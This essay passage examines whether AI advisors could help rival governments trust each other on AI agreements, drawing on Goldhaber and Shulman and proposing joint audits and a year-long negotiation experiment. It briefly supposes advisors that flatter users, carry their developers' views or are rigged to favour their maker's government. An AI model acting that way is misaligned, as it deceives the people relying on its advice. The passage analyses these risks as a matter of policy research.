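Trust in AI probably depends on how well it performs and whether people keep some control. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites a study of 248 people who used an AI agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights. Their trust varied with the quality of the agent's plans and how much they took part in carrying them out. A minister who has worked through small decisions with an AI for several years may therefore be better at judging when to rely on it than one who first consults it in a crisis. Surveying the same officials over those years could test this, but none of these experiments lasted nearly that long.

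### Advisors that rivals could both believe

AI advisors might make much of this persuasion unnecessary. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines that everyone in the world has an advisor that is good at finding the truth, and that these advisors share enough of their methods for people to trust one another's advisors. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is dangerous, the advisors would all say so, and each person would know that everyone else had heard the same thing. People who had kept quiet because they thought they were alone would then speak up, and governments would face a huge majority against racing ahead.

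Governments could reason in the same way. Goldhaber expects advisors to help them understand their strategic situation, including what their rivals are likely to do and which agreements would be stable. If everyone got the same good advice, it would provide much of what a coalition or a trusted channel does. This is probably the most serious challenge in the literature to the case for building coalitions through human effort.

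Goldhaber's proposal works only if people believe that other people's advisors are honest as well as their own. He warns that advisors may flatter their users, that companies may build in their own views about AI regulation, and that many developers will falsely claim to offer truthful AI. Trustworthy advisors may also take longer to build than merely clever ones. He insists that nobody should design an advisor to favour a particular policy, since that would destroy the trust it needs. Campaigners for a pause would lose that trust if they built an advisor to recommend one.

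A government has even more reason to doubt a model that its rival built. Suppose that Washington proposes an AI agreement and Chinese officials ask an American model whether to sign. They think the agreement is equally likely to be good or bad for China. An honest model would recommend signing 90 per cent of good agreements and 20 per cent of bad ones. A rigged model would recommend signing everything its maker's government proposed. If *q* is the chance that the model is rigged, a recommendation to sign multiplies the odds that the agreement is good by

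$$\frac{0.9(1-q)+q}{0.2(1-q)+q}$$

If the officials are sure the model is honest, its recommendation to sign raises their estimate from 50 per cent to 82. If they see a 30 per cent chance that it is rigged, the estimate rises to 68, and if they see an 80 per cent chance, it rises only to 54. Advice *not* to sign lowers the estimate to 11 per cent however suspicious the officials are, because only an honest model would give it. The numbers are invented, but the asymmetry is general. A rival's model can persuade a government to reject a bad deal much more easily than to accept a good one, and a better model does not help if the doubt is about who controls it.

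Each government could instead rely on its own model, as Carl Shulman expects leaders to do. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he also warns that an authoritarian government might select AI systems for how well they keep people loyal, and that its leaders would end up using the same systems. Their AI advisors could then misread a rival's sincere offer because official doctrine was to distrust that rival. Two models' answers can also agree for bad reasons, for example because their developers trained them on much the same text.

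Joint testing would help more. Shulman thinks AI could eventually be easier to check than a human advisor, because inspectors can examine how a system works and try it on any number of cases. He worries about coups, so he recommends intensive joint auditing of AI in the police and armed forces, with broad approval of the principles the systems follow. He compares this to American elections, which both parties help supervise because neither would accept a referee chosen by the other. Rival governments could test an AI advisor the same way, by writing the test questions together, trying to make it favour one side and confirming that both were running the tested version. The last step requires verification equipment that nobody has finished building.

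No experiment has come close to these conditions. The participants were mostly paid volunteers who met for about an hour, had little to lose and never needed to deal with each other again. None represented a government that could gain by breaking a promise. Researchers could get somewhat closer by recruiting retired officials and regular participants in unofficial US–China dialogues for a year of simulated negotiations with substantial prizes. Some pairs would use an AI advisor that both sides had tested, and others would have none. Near the end, the organisers would take the advisor away and offer one person in each pair a large reward for breaking an agreement. If the pairs who had used the advisor kept their word more often than the others, it had probably helped them build trust, but if they kept it less often, they had probably been relying on the advisor instead of on each other.
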